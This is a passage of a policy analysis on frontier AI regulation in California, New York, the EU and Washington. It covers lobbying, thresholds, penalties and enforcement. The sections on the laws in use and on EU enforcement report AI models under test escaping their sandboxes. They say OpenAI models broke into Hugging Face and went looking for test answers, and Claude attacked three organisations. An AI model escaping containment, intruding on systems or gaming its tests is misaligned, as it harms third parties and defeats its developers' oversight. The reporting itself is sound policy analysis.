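SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. The developer would then have had to test the model and hold it back if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. An outside auditor would have checked compliance, and companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether customers meant to train a covered model.

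The bill would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first offence, and up to 30% for a repeat offence, according to a later summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

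### What the companies wrote

Anthropic (2024) told an Assembly committee in July that it would support the bill only if legislators changed it. It wanted them to drop a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and to bar the state from suing over the content of a safety plan before any harm occurred. Under its proposal, companies would write and publish their own plans, and a developer would share liability for a catastrophe if a poor plan had contributed to it. Anthropic also asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident, narrower protection for whistleblowers, and no requirement that cloud providers check their customers.

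Legislators dropped the division and narrowed enforcement, but made few changes to the reporting deadline, the whistleblower clauses and the customer checks. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain.

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day to oppose the bill. It argued that federal agencies should handle the risk of AI-assisted weapons, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that engineers and companies might leave California. Wiener answered that OpenAI had not criticised any of the bill's provisions, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

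Meta criticised the provisions in a June letter, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, for "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and for placing unrealistic obligations on open-source developers. Google and Microsoft also sent lengthy letters against the bill. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) noted that all three companies wrote little about the bill's whistleblower protections.

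The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which held investments in nearly 100 AI companies, wrote the longest attack on the bill. It said that even young start-ups routinely spent more than $100 million on training, and that anyone who modified a covered model could fall under the law. Start-ups would have to hire lawyers for such duties, which large companies already had. The NVCA (2024), a trade association of venture investors, also warned that the bill could stifle innovation.

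Researchers were divided over the bill. GZERO Media (2024) reported that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported it. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which build or share open software, endorsed its aims but asked for changes to protect open-source work.

### Objections and replies

Critics said the bill's duties were too vague. An early version required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk, and Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the text explained this phrase only by saying that it did not mean certainty. Anthropic argued that safety methods were still a research problem, so a state agency might be wrong about which ones worked. Wiener partly conceded in August 2024, when the bill adopted the more familiar legal standard of "reasonable care". SB 53 later avoided the problem by requiring large developers to publish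 and follow their own safety methods instead of prescribing a standard.

The objection about open research was harder to answer. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* pointed out that a developer cannot switch off a copy of an open-weight model once someone else has downloaded it. Wiener replied that the shutdown duty covered only models under the developer's control, but Andreessen Horowitz thought this limit protected developers from responsibility for modified versions and not for the original model. Wiener made several changes in response to open-source developers, but House Science Committee Democrats (2024) said in a letter of 19 August that they still saw substantial problems in the bill's basic design.

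Other critics wanted the law to regulate harmful uses of AI, not the models themselves. Andreessen Horowitz noted that federal law already made it a crime to build biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks. Newsom's veto message made a milder version of this point, objecting that SB 1047 ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Anthropic gave the best answer, arguing that a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from using its product to plan an attack, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse and so should have a duty to try. This argument is less convincing for open-weight models, because users can retrain them to stop refusing.

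### From the veto to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended public disclosure, incident reporting and thresholds that the state could revise as the technology changed. Wiener based SB 53 on their report. His office presented the bill as a way to create a level playing field by building on promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made.

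Anthropic supported SB 53, but two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. In early September 2025 the legislature made more than a dozen changes to meet these concerns. It removed a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. It also limited some types of reportable incidents to those that caused actual harm. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

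SB 53 was close to what Anthropic had asked for in 2024. Developers got 15 days to report most incidents, contractors lost their whistleblower protection, and cloud providers had no duty to check customers. The bill was weaker than Anthropic's proposal in one respect, because it omitted the shared liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had made central.

### New York moves towards California

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for training, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Hochul signed it on 19 December but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance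 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed changes with legislative leaders, and signed them on 27 March 2026.

The amendments replaced the spending test with California's revenue threshold of $500 million. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, they also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. New York was stricter than California in other ways. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules.

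The table compares the final version of SB 1047 with the laws that followed.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Who had asked for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations; amendments removed a separate rule for cheaper models trained on the output of larger ones | Hochul wanted New York to match California |
| Cost or revenue | Training cost over $100m | Main duties apply above $500m in annual revenue | Computing costs over $100m; after amendment, revenue over $500m | Andreessen Horowitz attacked the cost test; critics of SB 53 wanted a narrower law; Hochul wanted to match it |
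| Duties | Safety protocol, testing, shutdown, audits, incident reports in 72 hours | Published safety plan and risk reports; incident reports in 15 days | Published safety plan; incident reports in 72 hours | Anthropic asked for company-written plans and 15 days; Andreessen Horowitz objected to audits and shutdown |
| Liability for harm | Developers may share it | No new liability | No new liability | Andreessen Horowitz opposed it; Anthropic wanted to keep it |
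| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1m per violation | $10m, then $30m; after amendment, $1m, then $3m | Critics of SB 53; Hochul |
| Open-weight models | Shutdown duty for copies the developer controls | No shutdown duty; otherwise the same rules as for closed models | No shutdown duty; otherwise the same rules as for closed models | Meta, the AI Alliance and Andreessen Horowitz |

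### Whether positions followed expected costs

If each company considered only its own costs under SB 1047, those facing the largest new burden should have opposed it most strongly, and Meta fits this prediction. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* calculated that Meta's largest model at the time had used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the threshold. But Andreessen Horowitz cited an estimate that training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year, and at that rate Meta would have crossed the threshold in about eight months. Because Meta released its models openly, it was also the most exposed to liability for what other people did with them.

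Anthropic also fits this pattern, since it had already applied a similar safety policy to two product launches and considered the burden reasonable for any company that could afford to train a covered model. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had less to fear from direct compliance costs, but they would have suffered if larger companies had stopped releasing open models.

OpenAI and Google do not fit this pattern. Both had published safety frameworks that Anthropic considered broadly similar to what the bill required, so their extra costs should have been close to Anthropic's, but both opposed the bill. OpenAI may have viewed its alternative to the state bill differently. It wanted federal rules and was supporting several bills in Congress, whereas Anthropic told Newsom that it doubted Congress would act in time. A company that expects a better rule from Washington loses less when a state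 bill fails. Events have so far supported Anthropic's forecast.

Elon Musk was an exception in the other direction. He said California should "probably" pass the bill, even though his company, xAI, was a frontier developer and would soon train models above the threshold. His belief that AI is dangerous may have influenced him more than the bill's costs to xAI.

Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill would help large technology companies at the expense of start-ups. If that had been the main effect, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI should have welcomed the bill, but they opposed it. Their opposition counts against the idea that the largest firms were using the bill to shut out competitors, though it could still have harmed start-ups.

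### A few losers and many winners

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety rule costs five companies $20 million each and is worth $5 to each of 40 million residents. The rule is worth having, because the public gains $200 million and the companies lose $100 million. Each company would still spend millions to defeat it, while hardly any resident would give up an afternoon to defend a $5 benefit.

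The changes to the California and New York laws largely follow this pattern. Audits, shutdown duties, liability and large penalties would have cost companies the most, and none became law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, observes that the enacted state bills mostly match what the industry was already doing. Both states kept the requirement to publish a safety plan, something leading developers had already promised to do.

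The public was partly organised, however. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, and labour unions and AI safety groups supported it. An earlier version passed the state Senate by 37 votes to 0. SB 1047 had passed both houses, so its opponents needed to persuade only the governor, and an organised minority has its best chance where one person can block a bill. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom opposing SB 1047, and Mission Local reports that they called the concerns behind it "hypothetical".

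### Firms that cannot tell whether they will win or lose

Concentrated costs do not explain why start-ups opposed a bill that exempted most of them. *Resistance to Reform* (1991), by Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik, offers another explanation. It shows that a majority can vote against a reform that would benefit a majority simply because some people cannot tell in advance whether they will gain from it. This can happen even if everyone is rational and nobody minds taking risks.

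Take 100 firms voting on a safety rule. Forty know that they will gain 5 each, perhaps because they already meet the standard and their customers will now trust them more. Of the other 60, 15 will gain 5 and 45 will lose 3, but none of the 60 knows which group it is in. Each therefore expects

(15 × 5 − 45 × 3) / 60 = −1,

and votes against. The rule fails by 60 votes to 40, although it would have left 55 firms better off and produced a total gain of 140. If the state imposed it anyway, the 15 lucky firms would discover that they had gained, and a vote to repeal it would fail by 55 to 45.

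A promise to compensate the losers would be as hard to believe here as in Acemoglu's argument. The 55 winners could easily afford the 135 needed to cover all the losses, but once the rule was in force they would have a majority without the losers' votes.

Andreessen Horowitz's letter describes something close to this uncertainty. A start-up exempt in 2024 could not tell whether it would stay exempt, because training runs were growing and the bill would have let the Frontier Model Division redefine covered models from 2027. Anthropic had tried out its own safety policy, so it was in the position of a firm that knew its costs. The comparison is limited because firms do not vote in legislatures and Andreessen Horowitz expected start-ups to lose, not just to face uncertain results.

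A coverage threshold can win over uncertain firms without promising them future payment. If the rule in the example exempts all 60, each can expect zero instead of −1 and has no reason to oppose it. The 40 firms that expected to gain still expect to gain. But the public loses whatever protection the 60 would have provided by complying.

The change from training cost to revenue made the exemption easier to rely on. A company knows its revenue for the previous calendar year, so each January it can tell whether the main duties apply. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, but only the legislature can change them. Earlier drafts had let the attorney general adjust them by regulation. A start-up can also raise and spend a great deal on training before it earns $500 million a year. It would still have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about its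 models, but not a safety plan.

The revenue test also reduced another problem with cost thresholds. The R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* complained that a company that trained a model early, at high cost, would stay regulated, while a rival could avoid regulation by waiting six months for computing to get cheaper. The new test has its own weakness, since a company with little revenue may train a dangerous model. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous, yet SB 53 kept the same computing threshold and applied its main duties to fewer companies.

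### The laws in use

SB 53 faced its first major test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated computing environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safeguards to measure their hacking ability, and that the models went looking for the answers to the test.

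A state official told legislators on 10 August that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. The law covers incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and some cases where a model deceives its developer, but not deception during a test designed to provoke it. Wiener, who sponsored SB 1047, believes that bill would have covered the attack. His view is untested because the bill never took effect, but it would have required audits. Outside investigators studied the attack, but OpenAI chose what they could examine. The state attorney general, Rob Bonta, has also opened an investigation.

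On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Anthropic and Meta had by then disclosed similar breakouts. OpenAI would probably have to improve its own monitoring anyway, so a common rule would add little to its costs and would also bind its rivals, much as an international treaty came to suit DuPont. The definition OpenAI proposed was also narrow. It would probably not cover another incident that July, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and posted to the software site GitHub.

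It is still unclear how many companies SB 53 covers and whether they comply. CSIS cites public estimates from May 2026 that put only three models above 10²⁶ operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, but outsiders often have to guess how much computing power a developer used. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, November 2026) still treated the choice of covered companies as an open question and called for fuller reporting of serious incidents.

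New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. By the same date, California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on whether to change the coverage thresholds. Wiener predicted in February 2026 that audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Illinois has since approved a similar law, SB 315, that requires outside audits.

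## The European Union: rules for large models and the interests of home companies

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers AI in the EU, a market of about 450 million people, wherever it is based. American developers make most of the leading models sold there, while most European AI companies adapt other firms' models or are trying to catch up by building their own. European governments were therefore writing rules that would fall mainly on foreign suppliers, but also on a few home companies they hoped would become rivals.

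The EU's bargaining power comes from the size of its market. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model regulation as a sequence of moves in which a government sets a rule, companies comply with it or evade it, the government enforces it or tolerates the evasion, and companies may finally leave. Leaving a large market is expensive, so a foreign developer will accept a costly rule to keep its European customers. But delaying a product costs less than leaving, and Meta and Apple have both held back AI models from Europe, citing legal uncertainty. European companies that would have built on those models also lose.

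### Three governments against binding duties

The European Commission's first version of the Act, proposed in April 2021, regulated uses of AI such as screening job applicants. After the release of ChatGPT, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to add duties for the makers of general-purpose models, which other companies adapt for many tasks. Negotiators were moving towards a compromise with extra duties for the most powerful models when France, Germany and Italy objected, and a meeting on 10 November broke up over the issue. Later that month the three governments circulated a paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first.

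France and Germany each had a developer to protect. Mistral had started in Paris that spring, and one of its advisers and shareholders, the former digital minister Cédric O, campaigned against the proposed duties. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, also lobbied for lighter rules. It announced about $500 million of new funding, partly from Bosch and SAP, in the same month as the joint paper. Italy had no comparable developer, so protecting a national champion cannot explain all three positions.

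The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. Every maker of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Makers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the dangers they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. As CSIS notes, the EU can also designate smaller models, and its rules cover harms that the American state laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

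Parliament won binding duties backed by fines. The three governments won a threshold above any model that Mistral or Aleph Alpha had then released, and an exemption for open-source models below it from the documentation duties. They also won a code of practice that companies could help write and use to show compliance. The London research institute Chatham House concludes that France and Germany, citing competitiveness, weakened the requirements. The threshold protected Mistral only briefly, because training runs kept growing and outside estimates put its largest 2024 model above that level.

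In February 2024, shortly before Parliament's final vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested €15 million in it. Some members of Parliament complained that Mistral had appealed to European independence for months while negotiating with an American company. Lancieri and colleagues cite Mistral as a case of partial regulatory capture, in which a company pulls rules away from the public interest and towards its own. The partnership does not prove that Mistral lobbied on Microsoft's behalf. But any maker of general-purpose models, European or American, stood to gain from lighter duties on such models, so a government defending its own developer also helped that developer's foreign rivals.

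### The maker of the model or the firm that adapts it

France, Germany and Italy wanted the Act to regulate applications, not the underlying technology. Like some critics of SB 1047, they argued that danger depends on use. The same model may be harmless in a word processor and dangerous in a medical screening tool, and the firm that builds the screening tool knows its patients and doctors better than the model's maker does. In November 2023, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, added the economic argument that if application builders had to meet strict safety rules, they would look for safer models, and model makers would compete to supply them.

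Supporters of placing duties on model makers replied that a firm adapting a model cannot inspect the training data or undo much of what the model has learnt, while one repair by the maker improves every product built on it. Small firms also have little power to demand information from a supplier the size of Google. In July 2026 the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, complained of Europe's "silence" after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

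Under the Act, a model's maker must give the firms that adapt it the documentation they need. An adapting firm has its own duties if its product is "high-risk", as software for hiring or credit decisions usually is. A firm that changes a model heavily can legally become its maker, and Commission guidelines of July 2025 suggest that this happens when the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Adapting firms can use a dedicated channel to report a maker that breaks the rules, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

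### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* models what can happen when a regulator places a safety duty on only one of two firms, a generalist and a specialist. The generalist brings the product to safety level g, and the specialist then raises it to b. With every cost and revenue parameter set to 1, the product earns revenue of b, the generalist spends g² and the specialist spends (b − g)². If they share revenue equally, the generalist's profit is b/2 − g² and the specialist's is b/2 − (b − g)².

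Without a rule, each firm adds safety until the cost of adding a little more equals its half of the extra revenue. Each firm adds 0.25, so the final safety level is 0.5. Each then receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 on safety and keeps 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.4, which is below the 0.5 the firms were already reaching. The generalist can now stop investing in safety, because the specialist must reach 0.4 anyway. The specialist spends 0.16 to get there alone and takes 0.2 in revenue, so it keeps 0.04, which is still better than abandoning the product. The generalist keeps 0.2, more than before, and the product's safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

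With equal shares, any floor on the specialist alone between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. Below 0.375, the generalist would lose more in revenue by investing less than it would save in costs, so it invests as before. A floor above 0.5 does raise safety, but the generalist contributes just enough to keep the specialist from leaving and takes all the profit.

| Rule, with revenue shared equally | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
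|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Specialist must reach 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In the full model, the firms agree on their revenue shares after the regulator announces the rule, and weak floors can still lower safety. In the paper's example, with a floor of 0.49 on the specialist, the generalist gets about 88% of the revenue and the specialist's profit falls to zero. The paper proves that, for any fixed split that gives both firms a share of the revenue, some weak floor on the specialist will lower safety. The range of harmful floors is wider when the generalist takes a larger share.

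Safety floors for both firms can double the level of safety and raise each firm's profit by a third. The firms could not achieve this by promising each other to invest more, because once the generalist had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn 0.313 by stopping at 0.75 and only 0.25 by continuing to 1. The generalist would foresee this and invest less from the start. A legal floor lets each firm rely on the other's effort, so both would be willing to pay something for it. If the two floors divide the work equally, both firms gain from any final standard between 0.5 and 1.5. Beyond 1.5 they would be better off without the rule, and beyond 2 they would stop making the product.

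The result depends on customers paying more for safer products. Much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who never bought the AI model, so a generalist might invest very little in preventing it even without a rule. It would then have little to cut in response to a floor on the specialist. The analysis also assumes a single generalist, whereas Mensch's argument relies on several makers competing and on buyers who can tell which model is safer. In such a market, a maker that stopped investing in safety might lose its customers. But few firms that adapt AI models can measure the risk of loss of control or of help with weapons, so competition seems more likely to improve everyday reliability than protection against catastrophes.

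The November 2023 proposal was close to the arrangement that has bad results in the model, with binding duties on applications and unenforced promises from the makers of general-purpose models. It would have suited Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which made such models, but most European firms in the supply chain adapted them and might have been worse off.

### The Code of Practice

The Act set out the makers' duties in general terms and left the details to a code of practice. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, began the drafting in September 2024. Nearly 1,000 participants took part, and a group of independent experts was in charge of the text. The experts published three drafts, then the final version on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late and three weeks before the duties took effect. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the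 last of which is only for makers of models with systemic risk.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the law applies either way, and a company that refused would have to find its own way of proving compliance. Signing also brought an advantage in the first year, when the AI Office promised to work closely with model makers, particularly those that had signed, according to EUbusiness.

Aleph Alpha, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Several of them had already published safety frameworks that resembled its safety chapter, so their extra costs were probably modest. CSIS points out that the code expects third-party evaluation in most cases for models with systemic risk, although the Act does not require it.

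Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. As with SB 1047, Meta's open releases may have raised its costs, because it could not easily monitor or correct a model that others had downloaded. By not signing, Meta gave up the easier route to compliance but could still argue that the Act required less than the code.

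xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Its choice shows an advantage of offering the chapters separately. A company that would have rejected the whole package could still accept the part on catastrophic risks. The disadvantage is that each company can leave out whatever costs it most. Chatham House describes the code as highly contested and, because it is not binding, vulnerable to geopolitical pressure.

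### The Digital Omnibus

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked the Commission to suspend the Act's main remaining duties for two years, both for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman replied the next day that there would be no pause. On 19 November the Commission proposed a pause for high-risk systems in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

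According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the proposal would have started the duties once technical standards were ready, or by December 2027 at the latest for most systems. Parliament and the national governments chose fixed dates instead. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and insurance, 16 months later than planned. For AI built into products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, they start on 2 August 2028, a year late.

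The delay can benefit some companies even after the new start dates. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are covered only if their design later changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in 2027 may therefore avoid the duties as long as it makes no significant changes to the design. Under the old timetable, it would have had to comply from launch. In return for the delay, supporters of stricter rules obtained stronger enforcement tools and a ban, starting in December 2026, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

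The duties on makers of general-purpose models kept their original dates, so until December 2027 the EU regulates the makers while many firms that adapt these models have lighter duties than originally planned under the Act. In the economic model above, a minimum safety standard for the generalist alone raises safety and shifts profit towards the specialist. If European AI works like that model, the delay favours European adapters over foreign makers, though the makers could recover some of the loss by charging more for access.

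### What caused the delay

The best-documented cause is unfinished preparation. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following harmonised European standards, but the standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for finishing them. The recitals to the amendments mention late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would serve as their single point of contact, a step due the previous August (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). Without standards or regulators, companies would have faced duties in August 2026 with little authoritative guidance on what those duties required.

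That evidence explains why the EU needed to act, but it doesn't fully explain why it chose a long delay. The Act lets the Commission write its own technical specifications when standards are late, and legislators could have postponed penalties while keeping the duties. Worry about growth probably made postponement more attractive. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had warned in an influential report in September 2024 that complex digital rules were holding European companies back. The Commission promised an "innovation-friendly implementation" of the Act when it proposed the amendments.

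Companies had asked for a delay and got part of one, which is consistent with successful lobbying. According to Chatham House, the digital industry reported spending $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, over 50% more than four years earlier. Lobbyists declare this spending themselves in a public EU register, as yearly totals that cover every law they follow. Readers cannot tell from these totals how much money went into the AI Act, what a company asked for in a meeting, or whether an official would have decided differently without the lobbying. The totals also rose while the EU was applying new laws on competition and online content to the same companies.

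American pressure is harder to connect with this delay. The US government objected to the Code of Practice in April 2025 and repeatedly attacked European digital rules during that year's trade dispute. But the EU kept the duties on general-purpose models, which fall mostly on American developers and would have been the obvious ones to postpone if Washington had determined the choice. ItIt postponed duties that weigh heavily on European banks, employers and manufacturers instead. American companies also benefited, because they sell high-risk systems too, and Chatham House lists fear of an American backlash, alongside industry pressure and worry about growth, as reasons for the EU's broader retreat from safety rules. Still, the choice of which duties to postpone suggests that domestic business had more influence than Washington.

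### Enforcement at the end of 2026

The European Commission gained the power to enforce model makers' duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order a company to reduce risks, impose fines and have a model withdrawn from the market. The Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", or informal discussions with each maker, and to use its formal powers if these are not enough. It has few staff for this work. The evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare cites a report by the research group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

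The AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August, as Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set went to leading developers and covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had stayed out of the informal discussions, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

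The hardest cases concern models that escaped during testing. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations after reaching the internet during a test. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learnt of some cases from the press. On 6 November the Commission asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had since changed, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

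It is unclear whether the Act covers such escapes, as Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted in October. The Act exempts research activities, much as California's SB 53 excludes some deception during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that it might instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission could then act without first proving that the escaped model was a product on the European market.

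The costs of a penalty would also fall unevenly. If it led to better security at OpenAI or Anthropic, people everywhere would be better protected, but any American retaliation would hurt European exporters. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate competition law in 2026, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Civil society groups want the Commission to act anyway. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that wrote to the Commission before August, expects the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years.

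Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent only requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

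## The fight in Washington over a national law and the power of the states

In Washington, the parties have argued at least as much about which government may write AI rules as about what the rules should contain, which was the main dispute among European governments. They disagree over preemption, in which a national law stops states from making or enforcing their own rules on the same subject. A developer that must already follow California's rules, and expects stricter laws in other states, may accept a national safety rule to avoid the state ones. The states and many safety groups could lose the country's only binding rules on frontier AI and get weaker ones in return.

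### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years and offered no federal safety rule in return. Senate rules let members remove parts of a budget bill that have little to do with the budget, so the Senate Commerce Committee, led by the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, rewrote the clause. According to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, a state would have had to comply with the moratorium to get funding from a federal broadband programme, so it could keep its AI laws only by forgoing the money.

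Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had objected to the moratorium, briefly agreed on a five-year version, but she withdrew her support. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted to remove it once they knew it would fail.

President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order that told several federal agencies, including the Department of Justice, to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws. The Commerce Department was to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws, and other agencies were to consider withholding their own grants. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states". Broadband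 Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that by June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts. Only Congress could clearly settle the matter, and a bill would need votes from members who wanted something in exchange.

### What a firm accepts depends on the alternative

Suppose the strictness of a rule is measured on a scale from 0, for no rule, to 10, for a ban on new frontier models. A developer prefers 2 and dislikes any other level in proportion to its distance from 2. If the alternative to a national law is 0, which is 2 away from what the developer wants, it accepts any national rule up to 4. If state laws would otherwise impose 7, which is 5 away, it accepts any national rule up to 7. The developer still prefers 2, but it accepts a stricter national rule because the alternative is worse for it.

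In practice the developer has to guess what the states will do. If it expects them to impose 7 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the expected distance from its preferred rule of 2 is 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. It will then accept a national rule of up to 4 + 3p, which is 5.5 at even odds. Each state law that passes raises p, so a state can influence the national bargain even though it has no vote in it.

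A safety group that prefers 9 makes the same calculation. If the alternative to a national rule is 0, the group gains from any such rule, and the bargaining range runs from just above 0 to 4. If the alternative is the states' 7, the group refuses anything lower and the developer refuses anything higher, so the two can agree only on 7, where neither gains.

The cost of complying with several different state laws can reopen the range of deals that both sides would accept. If it adds 1 to the developer's costs, the developer will accept a national rule of up to 8, and a deal between 7 and 8 helps both sides. A moratorium on state laws, by contrast, would have fixed the alternative to a national law at 0 for ten years, and developers could have negotiated any later national law from that starting point.

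Much also depends on whether the national law is a ceiling, which replaces both stricter and weaker state laws, or a floor, which replaces only the weaker ones. With a national floor of 5, the developer still faces 7 in any state that imposes it, so it needs some other reason to agree, such as wanting its rivals bound too. Real laws differ in kind as well as in strictness, so a firm may mind an audit more than a fine.

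### From a three-year freeze to a federal floor

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first serious attempt at a trade, a draft called the Great American AI Act. Developers with a frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire licensed auditors every six months. Violations could have cost them up to $1 million a day. In exchange, the draft would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop models, though states could still regulate how people use them. Both the audit requirement and the limit on state regulation would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

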